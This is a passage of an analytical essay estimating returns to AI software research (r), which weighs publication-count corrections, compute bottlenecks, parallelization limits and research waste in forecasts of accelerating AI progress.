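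The vision estimate also has to be converted from training efficiency to running efficiency. Davidson and Houlden argue that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models two to four times as efficient to run. Counting only this gain and ignoring new capabilities lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. A 12% correction would then determine whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, but the estimate is far too imprecise for that to mean much. They then raise r to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to make a trained model more efficient to run.

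### Models that use other inputs

The research inputs in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) are the leading AI company's staff, computing power and *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model does not use papers or authors as inputs. Once AI systems do all the research, the main question in the model is whether their research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

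In the December 2025 version, if only research taste improves, each doubling of how much AI speeds up research takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Because these are not doublings of software efficiency, the 20% cannot be converted directly into a value of r.

Illusory papers therefore have little effect on this forecast. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the AI Futures Project uses how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various other measures. Its staff figures could still have a similar problem to author counts. If later employees contribute less than earlier ones, staff growth overstates the growth in effort.

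Other assumptions have much larger effects on the dates this model predicts. The group's previous model mistakenly left out diminishing returns to software research. Correcting this, and assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, made the predicted dates about two years later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises another parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI systems can complete is easier than the last. Changing this parameter alone could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

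GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, does use r for software. The default r is 1.25, a rough value based on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. But GATE measures research input in dollars and assumes that doubling spending adds only about 27% to research labour. Doubling spending therefore eventually produces about 0.44 doublings of efficiency. Raising r by 12% would increase this to 0.49.

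GATE also uses an author count to set the starting level of spending. About 20,000 people published machine learning papers in 2019, and GATE raises this to 50,000 researchers for the present, at $100,000 each. An error in this estimate changes only the scale constant θ, not r.

### How r changes the pace

When AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β) in the simplest model. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Since β = λ/r, this can be written as

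next doubling time / last doubling time = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

If λ is 1 and r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 but halve it to 0.3 in this formula, because they assume that researchers' thinking accounts for half of software progress and experiments for the other half. A smaller exponent brings the ratio between successive doubling times closer to 1, so progress speeds up or slows down more gradually.

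| Estimate | r | Ratio of doubling times, exponent 1 | Ratio, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, author count | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Same, but effort per author halved in ten years | 1.63 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Same, and true progress was also 20% slower than measured | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Computer vision, 16-month doubling time | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Same, but effort per author halved in ten years | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
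| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Stockfish tests | 0.83 | 1.15 | 1.04 |

Halving effort per author does not move computer vision across the threshold of 1 with either measure of efficiency. It makes acceleration somewhat faster with one measure and the slowdown somewhat milder with the other. Only the switch to the 16-month doubling time takes vision below 1. Linear programming, which has little influence on these forecasts, is much more sensitive to effort per author.

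If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, then with an exponent of 1 and an r of 1.45, the formula reaches infinity after 5.2 months, the sum of all the doubling times. With an r of 1.63, it does so after 4.3 months. With an exponent of 0.3, the totals are 16 and 13 months. The choice of exponent changes the timing by a factor of about three, while the publication correction changes it by less than a fifth.

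Real software cannot improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden lower r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI systems that can automate all AI research, another very uncertain assumption that they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1, so whether r reaches 1 makes only a modest difference in the first year. If the first doubling takes a month and the exponent is 1, efficiency doubles seven times in the first year when r is 0.83, ten times when r is 0.96, and twelve times when r is 1.

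The odds of compressing three years into one also depend heavily on how fast progress is at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. At their assumed rate of one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings. If software progress held a constant pace after automation, it would have to be six times as fast as today to fit 24 doublings into a year.

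They draw the initial speed-up from between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and about 60% of the draws are above 6. That share is close to their headline figure, even though it assumes no acceleration. If r is 1.2 throughout the year, an initial speed-up of about 4.1 is enough. If r is 1.35, about 3.5 is enough, which raises the odds by about seven percentage points.

The publication correction probably affects the odds of very large jumps more than the odds of smaller ones. In one variant of the model, AI takes over research gradually and r starts at 1.7 instead of 1.2. The chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one rises from 56% to 59%, while the chance of compressing at least ten rises from 17% to 32%. The higher r doesn't explain all of this increase, because the variant also starts further from software's limits.

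### The adjustment for computing power

How computing power is treated can easily matter more than the publication correction. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two-thirds on computing power, holding the number of chips constant divides r by about three. The vision estimate then falls from 1.45 to 0.48 or, with the correction for effort per author, from 1.63 to 0.54.

The publication correction would cancel this adjustment only if r in computer vision were 3 before the adjustment. That would require effort per author to have fallen 27-fold in ten years. If the average author worked full time on vision in 2012, the average author in 2022 would have worked on it for about two weeks of the year. Some people on long author lists may do that little, but it is not a plausible average.

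Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 0.75 to allow for computing power that stops growing. If they multiplied by one-third instead and kept their other steps, their median r would be about 0.53 and 21% of the draws would be above 1. Correcting for a halving of effort per author would raise that share to 27%.

However, it is far from clear that one-third is the right factor. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If every useful experiment needed half as much compute each time software efficiency doubled, a fixed stock of chips could run twice as many experiments after each doubling. The number of experiments would then grow as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the threshold for r would return to 1.

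AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and AI researchers could similarly test ideas on small models. They could find more bugs before starting an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents the sceptic's reply that the savings from more efficient experiments eventually run out. Once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, each new idea still requires more experiments because ideas get harder to find, so adding AI researchers cannot help much if they are all waiting for the same chips.

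The strength of this reply depends on which experiments matter. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important ones use about as much computing power as training the best models. As companies acquired more chips, they trained larger models, so they could not run many more of these experiments. If progress was fast anyway, it did not depend on running more of them, and keeping their number constant would slow it less. But if progress came mainly from smaller experiments, which did become more numerous, fixed hardware could slow it considerably.

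### Whether more researchers can work at once

An r above 1 might not lead to accelerating progress even with enough computing power. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that some work has to happen in order, whereas the usual models let progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, test them and then build on the results.

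Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, the tools that let many researchers divide up their work and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. If these tools improve at least as fast as research input grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later, or it may settle at a faster steady rate.

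In Trammell's model, an r below 1 is more informative than an r above 1. If r is below 1, meaning that algorithms have improved more slowly than research input has grown, progress on fixed inputs does not explode. If r is above 1, the result also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. A correction to publication counts that raised an estimate of r from 0.95 to 1.05 would therefore remove one reason to expect progress to slow, but it would not show that progress would accelerate.

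### Whether AI researchers would repeat the waste

A corrected r is useful for forecasting only if AI systems doing research would avoid the waste that made the original estimate too low. Some of that waste could come from human researchers' career incentives. A doctoral student may need a certain number of papers to get a job, and a paper reporting an illusory gain counts as long as reviewers accept it. AI systems that a company uses to improve its own software have no such need to publish.

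If the share of wasted effort has been constant, removing the waste speeds up research only once. Suppose 40% of research effort is wasted. Without the waste, useful effort is 1.67 times as large, and if λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 36% faster. But r stays the same, so the ratio between successive doubling times does too.

If waste grew with the size of the field, removing it also raises r. When κ, which measures how quickly waste grows, is 0.1, removing the waste raises r in computer vision from 1.45 to 1.61. If λ would be 1 without waste, each doubling takes about 0.77 times as long as the last when AI researchers avoid the waste and 0.82 times as long when they repeat it.

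The corrected r is also more relevant if effort per author fell because newcomers were less able or spent less time on research. A company that runs twice as many copies of the same AI model would not lower the average in this way, because the new copies are as able as the old ones and can work on the problem full time.

Other waste comes from noisy tests, and AI systems doing research could repeat it even though they have no careers to advance. In METR's experiments with a training contest, newer AI models did better than older ones but still wasted some of their effort on changes fitted too closely to the contest.

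An AI system that keeps the highest score will report larger illusory gains as more computing power lets it run more experiments. Suppose it tests 100 useless changes once each and the results vary at random along a bell curve. On average, the best change will appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original. With 10,000 useless changes, that figure rises to about 3.9.

This kind of waste is easy to reduce if the experiments are small. Running the best 100 of the 10,000 changes ten more times each would add only 1,000 runs, or 10%, and would expose most of the lucky results. It is much harder to repeat a training run that takes months and uses most of a company's chips. AI researchers may therefore avoid illusory gains in small experiments but still make expensive mistakes when they apply the results to large models.

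Researchers may get in one another's way as their number grows. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make software progress only 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher think 30 times as fast would make progress 5.5 times as fast. Crowding will matter more if AI companies use efficiency gains mostly to run more copies of their AI systems than if they use them to make each copy faster.

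We can't easily tell whether AI systems doing research would crowd one another more than people do. Trammell notes that they can share code and records of experiments without years of training, which should prevent some duplication. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, so thousands of them may choose nearly the same experiment. If crowding reduces their output as much as it reduced human researchers' output, forecasters should keep the uncorrected r.

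Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Researchers could also retest every gain the groups report. If the share of real gains fell as the groups grew, the agents would be repeating the kind of waste that κ describes. If the share stayed constant and larger groups still made disproportionately little progress, duplicated work would be a more likely explanation than illusory gains.
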